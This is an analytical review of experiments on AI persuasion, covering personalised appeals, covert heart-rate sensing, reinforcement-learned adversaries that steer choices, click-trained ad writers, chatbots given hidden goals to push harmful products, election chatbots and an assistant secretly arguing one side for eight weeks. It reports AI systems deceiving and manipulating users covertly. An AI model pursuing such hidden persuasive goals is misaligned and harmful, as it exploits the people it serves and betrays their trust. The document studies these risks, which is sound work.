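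In the first study, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The same GPT-4.5 posts made up half of those used in each study. Only the human writers changed, from trained behavioural scientists to laypeople writing for readers like themselves. The new benefit might come mainly from the human posts, but the study can't confirm this. People "liked" GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts about equally in both studies. Money given to one charity wasn't available for another, so the result shows which appeals win a competition for donations, and personalisation may not raise total giving.

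Researchers also disagree about what kind of personal data to use. Matz and Jacob Teeny argued that the test by Hackenburg and Margetts was bound to fail because it relied on simple demographic facts instead of detailed psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but rarely have personality tests. They agreed that richer data might work better, and denied claiming that personalisation can't work. Both sides have a point, because demographic data are right for testing what an ordinary campaign can do today, but poor for testing what a company with access to people's private messages could do.

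The studies also measure different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts count direct measurement of attitude change as a strength of their study, and they say several of the studies with opposing findings lacked it. A message that suits someone's personality may strike them as more persuasive without changing their mind. In Caffier's first study, people's ratings of how persuasive a post was correlated at only 0.34 with how much they gave.

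### Reading the listener's body

During a conversation, some devices can collect data that the user never chose to give. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the chatbot argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements after each turn, either secretly or openly, with instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone.

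While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Across all the conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale, with a wide interval of 0.06 to 1.07. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

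These are large effects for such a small study, and the measurements may not have caused them. When the researchers turned sensing off, they also removed the instructions to consider the person's state. The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing on. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, so it may have persuaded people just by being more assertive. In an earlier test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both measurements and instructions, but in only 15% when it had instructions alone. The measurements therefore changed what it wrote, but nobody tested whether it had identified people's feelings correctly. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat.

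The sensing's advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 after the researchers told people about it. The disclosure may not explain the drop, because it always came halfway through the session, when people may have grown tired or become used to the chatbot.

### What a long history could add

None of these experiments gave a persuader anything like the information that a personal assistant collects. A person who uses one every day for a year may tell it about their debts, arguments with their partner and fears about their health. It also sees how they respond to advice. A typical experiment gives the persuader a handful of facts and lasts one message or conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised messages, and called for research on repeated exposure.

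The small effects so far are weak evidence about such assistants. Adding more facts barely helped in the political experiments, but this may be because a tenth demographic fact adds little to the first nine. A person's history can include direct evidence of what works on them, for example that they ignore statistics but often follow a friend's example. In the formula, this would reduce wrong guesses about which message suits them, though there would be no gain if the same argument works best on everyone. The gain could also be larger outside politics. A bank's assistant that knows someone is worried about next month's rent could choose when to offer a loan as well as how to word the offer.

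A long relationship may also make people trust the assistant, which would make it more persuasive even if it remembered nothing. To separate trust from information, researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant for months and randomly give the persuader their real history, a stranger's history or none. Half the participants would talk to their usual assistant and the rest to an unfamiliar one. The experiment should test both a small and a large model. If the history helps both equally, a company with intimate data could be a powerful persuader without a frontier model. But small models may be bad at finding the one useful remark in a year of conversation, in which case companies with both the histories and the largest models would gain most.

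## Systems built for one kind of decision

A company can influence what people do without changing their opinions or giving them reasons. It can make one choice more likely by controlling which offers they see, when a discount appears or what happens after each click. A system that does only this needs no language, so it can be far smaller than a chatbot.

### Steering choices without words

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such systems for three simple games. They worked in three stages:

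1. People play the game while nobody tries to influence them. The researchers use the records to train a small neural network that predicts a player's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. This "learner model" can then stand in for a human player.
2. The researchers train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning against the learner model. The adversary controls one feature of the game, within fixed limits, and gets a reward when the learner model behaves as the researchers want. The learner model plays instantly and costs almost nothing, so training can run for hundreds of thousands of steps.
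3. New people play against the adversary. In two of the games, the learner model keeps track of each person's choices, and the adversary uses this record to pick its next move.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever their choice paid. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square, so it couldn't give one square more payments than the other. The 157 people who played against it still chose the square it favoured 70% of the time.

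It did this by timing the rewards. In simulated games, it first rewarded several choices of the favoured square in a row. Once the player had settled on that square, it assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. These rewards counted towards the 25, but the player never saw them. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and switched back. The adversary then put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

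The second game tested self-control. Over 350 turns, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which came up one time in ten. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and had no information about the player. The 139 people who saw its order made 11.7 mistakes on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw a random order. The adversary had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

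The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units worth a cent each and could send any number of them to a trustee. The researchers tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. One adversary played the trustee with the goal of earning as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary had the goal of equalizing earnings. Playing with 155 investors, it produced a smaller gap between the investor's and trustee's earnings than random repayment did. The same method can make people cooperate to their own benefit as well as exploit them.

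### Why a narrow task is easier

Going by the layer sizes that Dezfouli and colleagues report, the adversary in the squares game had fewer than 20,000 parameters. The small Llama in the British persuasion experiments had 8 billion, at least 400,000 times as many.

The adversary could be this small because the game was so limited. The adversary had only four possible moves each turn, while a chatbot can write practically anything. It also got feedback after every choice. A player makes about 100 choices in one game, so the 484 people whose records trained the learner model supplied roughly 48,000 choices, nearly as many examples as the British reward model had. Each of the reward model's examples took a whole conversation to collect.

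Some businesses have similar conditions, though political campaigns rarely do. A mobile game awards or withholds a prize after every round, and a shopping app can test different times for offering the same customer a discount throughout the year.

The study didn't vary the stakes, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well when people have more to lose and a reason to think harder. A bad choice in the squares game cost one cent, and players knew nothing about the squares except the results the adversary controlled. Someone choosing a mortgage can look at other lenders, ask a friend or wait a week.

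The adversary's success also depends on how well the learner model predicts people. The adversary got the learner model to choose the favoured square 76.4% of the time, but got real people to do so only 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the training data. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that never came up in ordinary play, where the learner model's predictions are poor.

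In a test with artificial players, these systems worked much less well against opponents they hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and it got Q-learning to choose the favoured square 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the opponents, most of the effect disappeared. The rate was only 55.2% for the adversary trained on human data when it played Q-learning, and 58.1% for the one trained on Q-learning when it played the model of human players. People probably differ from each other less than they differ from Q-learning, but a company with a new product or a new group of customers might still have to collect new data.

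### Adverts trained on clicks

Advertising provides frequent feedback from people spending real money. Meta offers advertisers on Facebook a tool that suggests new wordings for their adverts. Its first version ran on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate well-rewritten adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which also learned from clicks.

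Advertisers had often tried several wordings with the same picture and audience settings. For each pair of wordings, Meta knew which had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write adverts that scored higher. They added a length penalty because the model tended to write adverts that were too long.

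From February to April 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. These advertisers created about 640,000 advert variations over ten weeks. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand views. Given the reported standard error, the true gain could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%.

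This agrees with the British experiments, in which a reward model helped the Llama models much more than imitation did. But both of Meta's models were small and specialised, so the test can't show whether AdLlama writes better adverts than a frontier model with a good prompt.

Some of the gain may also have come from having more variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 for the others, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from when it favoured the best performers. Clicks are also only a rough guide to sales, because an advert can attract many curious people who buy nothing. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

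A model trained on clicks can learn crude tricks. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, ordinary fine-tuning on the results of headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made the headlines more exaggerated and narrowed their vocabulary. Readers would presumably tire of such headlines, but the old click data don't show when.

Meta also has an advantage in the quality of its data. A smaller publisher may only have records of how its headlines performed over time. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns that outside events can influence both what a publisher writes and how many people click, so a model trained on such records may learn to link a headline's wording to clicks that the events caused. Randomised tests avoid this problem. The same paper cites work by Angelopoulos and others, whose models, trained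 on the results of such tests, wrote email subject lines that attracted more clicks than human-written ones.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

Most experiments on how conversation affects choices use a general-purpose model and give it one goal, so only its instructions are narrow. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions with help from GPT-4o. The financial decisions were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes online. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work.

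Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a cheap one with an expensive subscription. People rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of GPT-4o was told to help the user. A manipulative version had the hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

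| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, but the gap is large either way.

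Sabour and colleagues conclude that a simple hidden goal can be as effective as established psychological tactics. This would make manipulation easy, since anyone can write a prompt with a goal in it. However, the prompt for the "simple" version also awarded points for steering the user and told the model to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and consider the vulnerabilities that came with their personality. All three versions received the user's personality scores. The result therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little once GPT-4o has been told to look for weaknesses.

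Even that is not very certain, because each group had only about 39 people. The list could plausibly have made a difference of ten points in either direction. People's ratings changed somewhat more with the tactics than without them in the financial decisions, and somewhat less in the emotional ones. Still, the overall result fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that more manipulative tactics often don't bring more influence.

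GPT-4o's training data presumably covered most common sales tricks already. A written list might help a small model much more, but the study didn't include any small models.

People rarely seemed to notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative version described it as helpful. In the financial decisions, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when GPT-4o had only the goal, and 28.9% did when it also had the tactics. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did in either case. But the participants were choosing for an imaginary user and didn't spend money, so they had little reason to be suspicious.

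In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used choices that affected participants' pay. Participants starting a savings plan chose between two providers of funds that tracked the same invented index. One provider was always better, however the index performed, but this was hard to see from the fees.

Suppose provider A charges 2 units for each purchase and takes 20% of the final value, while provider B charges 4 units and takes 10%. Someone who invests 10 units each period gets (10 − 2) × 0.8 = 6.4 with A and (10 − 4) × 0.9 = 5.4 with B, before any growth or loss. Someone who invests 50 gets 38.4 with A and 41.4 with B. The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so A is always better for the first person and B for the second. With these fees, the two providers are equal for someone who invests 20. Because one choice is a mistake, the researchers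 didn't need to know how much risk anyone wanted to take.

The adviser was GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. The share of people choosing the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when the chatbot promoted that provider, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The effects were about the same when participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

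Human advisers, who earned a commission for successful persuasion, also influenced people, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot beat them by 9.9 points when promoting the better provider and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. These advisers were ordinary participants. In a further test, professional financial advisers narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Greubel and colleagues tried to find out why the chatbot did better. It exchanged about as many messages as the humans and used similar arguments, though its replies were longer. The researchers had GPT-5 mini score every conversation for persuasiveness, and these scores accounted for much of the gap. But GPT-5 mini was scoring its own conversations as well as the humans', so the scores may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

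The study suggests that an AI financial adviser doesn't need the largest available model to be persuasive, although it didn't compare the adviser with a larger model. It provides less evidence about the assistants many bank customers use today. Greubel and colleagues point out that Bank of America's assistant Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, gives predefined responses and isn't built on a large language model.

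*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 Americans. Some served as persuaders, and the rest answered ten questions with two possible answers each. Some questions tested general knowledge, some included an invented answer, and others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Quiz takers worked alone or chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer.

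| Quiz taker | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the quiz questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against it. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders received £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee, which gave both groups a reason to try, though most people had a small chance of winning one.

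About 91% of the people who chatted with Claude realised that it was an AI, so persuading them evidently didn't require hiding this. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't establish why. People may have become warier as they saw more of Claude's arguments. If so, an assistant someone uses every day might have less influence than a first conversation suggests.

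### From one domain or country to another

In all three studies of advisers, people faced an unfamiliar choice with little information beyond what the adviser told them. The quiz study banned web searches, and the fund and the fitness tracker had no brand. An adviser is likely to have more influence in this situation than when people already have an opinion or can easily check the advice.

This could also explain why financial decisions often seem easier to influence than others. Sabour and colleagues found harmful switches in 49.4% of financial decisions and 32.2% of emotional ones, across all three versions of GPT-4o. They suggest that people trust AI to be objective about numbers but rely on their own intuition about feelings. But people may simply already know how they like to handle an argument with a friend, while they have never seen the fitness tracker before.

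Akbulut and colleagues also found the strongest effects in finance, where participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one before and after talking to Gemini 3 Pro. The effects were weaker on public policy and weakest on health, where people chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers conclude that results in one of these domains do not reliably predict results in another.

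The order of the three domains might depend on how the researchers designed the tests. They compared Gemini's effect with that of information cards, which presented financial analysts' opinions in finance and focus group reviews in health. The cards were unusually effective in health, so they were harder for Gemini to beat there. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, and the researchers think its safety training may have made it stick more closely to the information in its instructions. A model with different safety training might do much better on the same task.

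The study also compared 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. India differed significantly from one of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the United States and the United Kingdom showed no significant difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing beliefs but more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, so measuring only beliefs would have underestimated how readily they act.

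However, these comparisons pooled the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards. They show that people in India changed their minds and acted at different rates from people elsewhere, which they might have done without any AI. To show that Gemini's influence varies by country, the researchers would have to measure the gap between the Gemini and card groups in each country and compare those gaps. The policies and the amounts of money also differed between countries. The bonus that people could donate was $3 in the United States and 180 rupees (about $2) in India, while the extra bonus they could invest was $1 in the United States and 180 rupees in India.

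So it's reasonable to distrust predictions from one country to another, but the study doesn't establish how far AI persuasion itself differs between them.

### Specialised and general models on the same decision

No study found so far compares a purpose-built system with a general-purpose model on the same real decision. The squares game did not include a general-purpose model, Meta compared two specialised models, and the advisers were all general-purpose models given instructions.

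The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Wine Access, an American online wine shop. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes three randomised trials that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran there. The shop sends about 27,500 subscribers two emails a day, each promoting a single wine. In each two-week trial, some customers got emails written by the shop's three writers, some by an AI, and some by an AI and then edited by a person, while a control group got none.

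In two trials, the AI was a custom model trained on five years of the shop's most successful emails. In the third, it was Claude with a simple prompt. Profits from all three kinds of email were far above the control group's. They were generally indistinguishable from one another, except in the Claude trial, where the AI's emails earned significantly more gross profit than the staff's. Projected annual profits were about $5.5 million with Claude and $5 million with the staff, although Chicago Booth attributes the difference as much to savings on salaries as to better writing.

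This result doesn't support the idea that a shop needs its own specially trained model. If anything, Claude did slightly better against the writers than the custom model had, but the trials took place at different times, so the wines or the season could explain the difference. The custom model had also learned only from successful emails, an approach that has worked poorly in other experiments. A model trained on randomised sales data, the way Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, might have beaten both.

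Wine Access could test this fairly easily by sending customers emails from both models for the same wines in the same two weeks, but it might not have enough customers to detect a small difference. The AEA RCT Registry's *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* lists 9,000 customers for each kind of email in one of these trials, and only a fraction of them would buy any particular wine. Meta needed almost 35,000 advertisers, each reaching many people, to detect a 6.7% gain in clicks, which are much more common than purchases.

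## From experiments to effects in public life

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to listen. Outside a study, a persuader first has to find people and get their attention, and any change of mind has to last until they vote or buy something. A simple formula combines these steps:

influence = N × e × τ × d

N is the number of people the persuader contacts, e is the share who engage, τ is the average effect on those who do, and d is the share of that effect that remains when they decide. Suppose the free-bus campaign texts 100,000 people and 2% reply. If the chat turns 5% of those who reply into supporters and 40% of the effect lasts until the vote, the campaign gains 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 40 supporters. Using a model twice as persuasive or texting twice as many people would each raise the gain to 80.

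### Paying for attention

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and pointed out that most research on AI persuasion covers only the second. In their own experiments on acceptance, with 10,417 participants, chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts and videos of human advocates. For example, the chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

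To find out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, the researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting them to do so. They then estimated the cost per person persuaded for at least a month.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per chat or view | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
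| Paid chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because of an uneven assumption, which the researchers acknowledge. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot's effect would carry over in full. With the median answer, the YouTube advert would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers also counted anyone who came to support a policy as a "vote", though getting someone to change candidates may be much harder.

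Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1 to chat with a chatbot, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about 50% more persuasive than a human advocate's video on the tuition policy. But a gain of that size in τ would persuade no more people than raising the response to the advert from 0.9% to 1.3%.

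The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The figures for chatbots fit this pattern. In the British experiments, even the conversations expected to be most persuasive had only 1.7 times the average effect, while a month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million Americans, about 380 times the number of Prolific users in the United States.

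Simon also considers attention a more serious bottleneck than persuasiveness. But a better model might also write opening messages that more people answer, which would raise e as well as τ. Most experiments couldn't detect this because participants had agreed to talk before they read any messages.

### Chatbots in three elections

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that measured τ for the choice between candidates in a national election, a harder question than most. Their chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 citizens rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the median conversation lasted about six minutes.

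When the conversations focused on policy, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her, and chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the shift towards Harris at about four times the effect of the average advert tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved the other side's supporters by up to 10 points.

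The American effects are small compared with those in the British experiments on policy issues, where people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. Most Americans had probably already heard a lot about both candidates, while few people have settled opinions on all 707 policies the British experiments covered.

David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP that about 1 in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, as did roughly 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland. He cautioned in the AFP report, which Vanguard published, that voting intentions aren't the same as votes. The petition experiments are a reason to take this caution seriously, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how much it affected signing.

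### How quickly the effects fade

Several studies went back to their participants later, and all found that much of the effect had gone.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | One month | About a third |
| British policy issues, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| US college tuition, share in favour | Five weeks | About 38% |
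| US college tuition, average of three ratings | Five weeks | 57% |
| Contest with expert persuaders | Typically ten months | 14% |

The US election figure comes from Rand, who also told AFP that about half the effect remained in Britain, somewhat more than Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint. The two tuition figures describe the same people at the same time, so the same effect can seem fairly durable or mostly gone depending on the measure.

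In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 14% of the effect remained after ten months. Almost nothing would have remained if the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, so people seem to lose most of it early and keep a small part for much longer. The remaining effect is hard to measure. It was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

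The fading of a persuasive effect matters more for some decisions than for others. A campaign that talks to voters in March needs the effect to last until November, but it can avoid most of the loss by waiting until the final week. A shop hopes to make the sale within minutes, so the effect has little time to fade. Claude's effect on donations to Save the Children was no longer detectable months later, but the charity already had the money from the first conversation.

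### Texting voters in 2026

The best evidence on how many voters will talk to a campaign's AI comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts using an AI bot, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with it. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such bots, reported over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, or about 1.2%.

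These bots are general-purpose models with narrow instructions and a chosen audience. Convos.ai, another supplier, loads its bot with a campaign's website, speeches and press releases, and its founder says the bot discusses nothing else. A small model with a good brief might be able to do that job.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Tadepalli says this figure comes from the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, but it is a supplier's claim about its own product. An hour of texting may also include long gaps between messages.

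Neither set of figures includes a control group, so they show how many people replied but not whether anyone changed their vote. Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and 1 in 25 of those switch, as in the US election experiment. The campaign would have 17,000 conversations and switch 680 votes. If it sends the texts a month before the election and only a third of the effect lasts, it would gain about 230 votes.

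This calculation assumes that people who answer a political text are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that the 1 in 25 wouldn't have switched anyway. People who reply may already support the candidate, which would leave few votes to win. Or they may be unusually undecided, in which case the estimate of 680 is too low.

Annoyance at the messages could cancel the campaign's gain in votes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that participants in most persuasion research have to see the AI's messages, and that this research doesn't examine whether they consider such outreach legitimate. In the example, 983,000 people receive a text and don't reply. If the text turned 1 in 1,000 of them against the candidate, the campaign would lose more votes than it gained.

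These bots also sort voters, and one that does this well could be useful even if it changed nobody's mind. Convos.ai scores every voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi telephoned people the bot had marked as strongly opposed to him and planned to have volunteers follow up other conversations.

### Whether the election results show that AI persuasion failed

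Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in a study doesn't lead to persuasion in the real world. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending. If AI messages had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

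This is the weakest step in his argument. Polls can be wrong because they reach the wrong people or misjudge who will turn out, and an error in the Democrats' favour could easily hide a small gain for Republicans. The 680 switched votes in the example would change the gap between two candidates by only about 0.14 points, even if all million people voted. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a four-point polling error. Polls would also have picked up any persuasion that happened before people answered them.

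The spending is weak evidence about chatbots in any case. Viewers usually can't question an AI-generated advert as they could a chatbot, and a campaign may use AI because it is cheap. Tadepalli cites campaigns' admissions that the adverts weren't very effective. To find out whether AI had helped, a campaign would have to randomly assign some areas to AI-generated adverts and others to ordinary ones or none.

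He is more convincing about why experiments may exaggerate AI's persuasive effect. Participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and tend to trust the AI. The low reply rates support the first point. Together, these points suggest that e is small and that τ may be smaller outside the laboratory, but they don't show that persuasion fails there. The Zurich researchers' secret AI accounts also persuaded some Reddit posters who had never joined a study, though those posters had asked strangers to argue with them.

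### Influence operations without an audience

Foreign influence operations are another place to look for AI persuasion, because the people running them have money and few scruples. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads from 1 to 6. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

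A persuasive post has no effect if nobody reads it. The operations therefore support the view that reach limits influence, but they don't show whether ChatGPT's arguments would have worked on a real audience. OpenAI can also report only operations that use its models and that it catches. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computers wouldn't appear in its records.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but this is only an impression. Many accounts repeating a claim could make it seem popular even if no single post is persuasive, and his evidence doesn't test this.

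### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Users come to an AI assistant, so it doesn't have to find an audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when such an assistant secretly takes a side. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a specially built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

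Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller effect may well be zero. The abstract gives no margin of error, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. If the groups were about equal in size, each had some 1,050 people, and the 95% margin on a simple comparison would be about ±0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might halve that margin, but the effect of 0.034 would still be within it. On the same estimate, even the top of the range would be only about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

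The open conversation also had a timing advantage because it came at the end of the study. If only a third of its effect lasted a month, the remaining effect would still be about 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the stealth effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is the best direct evidence for that view, but its small average effect could have two causes. People may have resisted or ignored the hidden arguments (a small τ), or they may seldom have mentioned the policy (a small e). If the subject came up for only one user in ten, an average of 0.034 across all users would mean an average of 0.34 among those who discussed it, almost the same as in the open conversation.

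The difference matters for other subjects. People may go eight weeks without discussing economic policy, but many regularly ask an assistant what to buy or whether a symptom is serious. An assistant could also bring up a subject unprompted, which this one didn't do.

### What real assistants told voters

Estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on Princeton University's CITP Blog. The Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *دراسة أميركية* on a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. Given the chance to use one before the midterms, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

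In the Princeton study, by contrast, 160 people put set questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts just before the election, and it made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Yale participants could have longer conversations, in which the chatbot could ask about their views, and this may explain much of the difference.

The Princeton team also compared answers with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and off. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This slant is small and runs in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so it is more likely to reinforce people's views than to help one side win. Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

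CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that when the Princeton team repeated the test a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 5.5% of answers. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The cause of these changes isn't certain, but they show how quickly a widely used assistant's answers can change. A campaign would need millions of separate conversations to reach as many people with a new message.

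### Two ways to influence a million people

Suppose that all one million people in the earlier example use the same assistant, and that it shifts 1 in 100 of them towards its owner's candidate. It would then shift 10,000 people, nearly 15 times as many as the texting bot's 680, although the bot is four times as persuasive with each person it talks to. The table also shows how the results change under different assumptions.

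| Persuader | People who engage | Share who switch | People who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting bot | 17,000 | 1 in 25 | 680 |
| Texting bot, 60% as persuasive | 17,000 | 1 in 42 | about 410 |
| Assistant that everyone uses | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Same assistant, if only 8% discuss the election with it | 80,000 | 1 in 100 | 800 |

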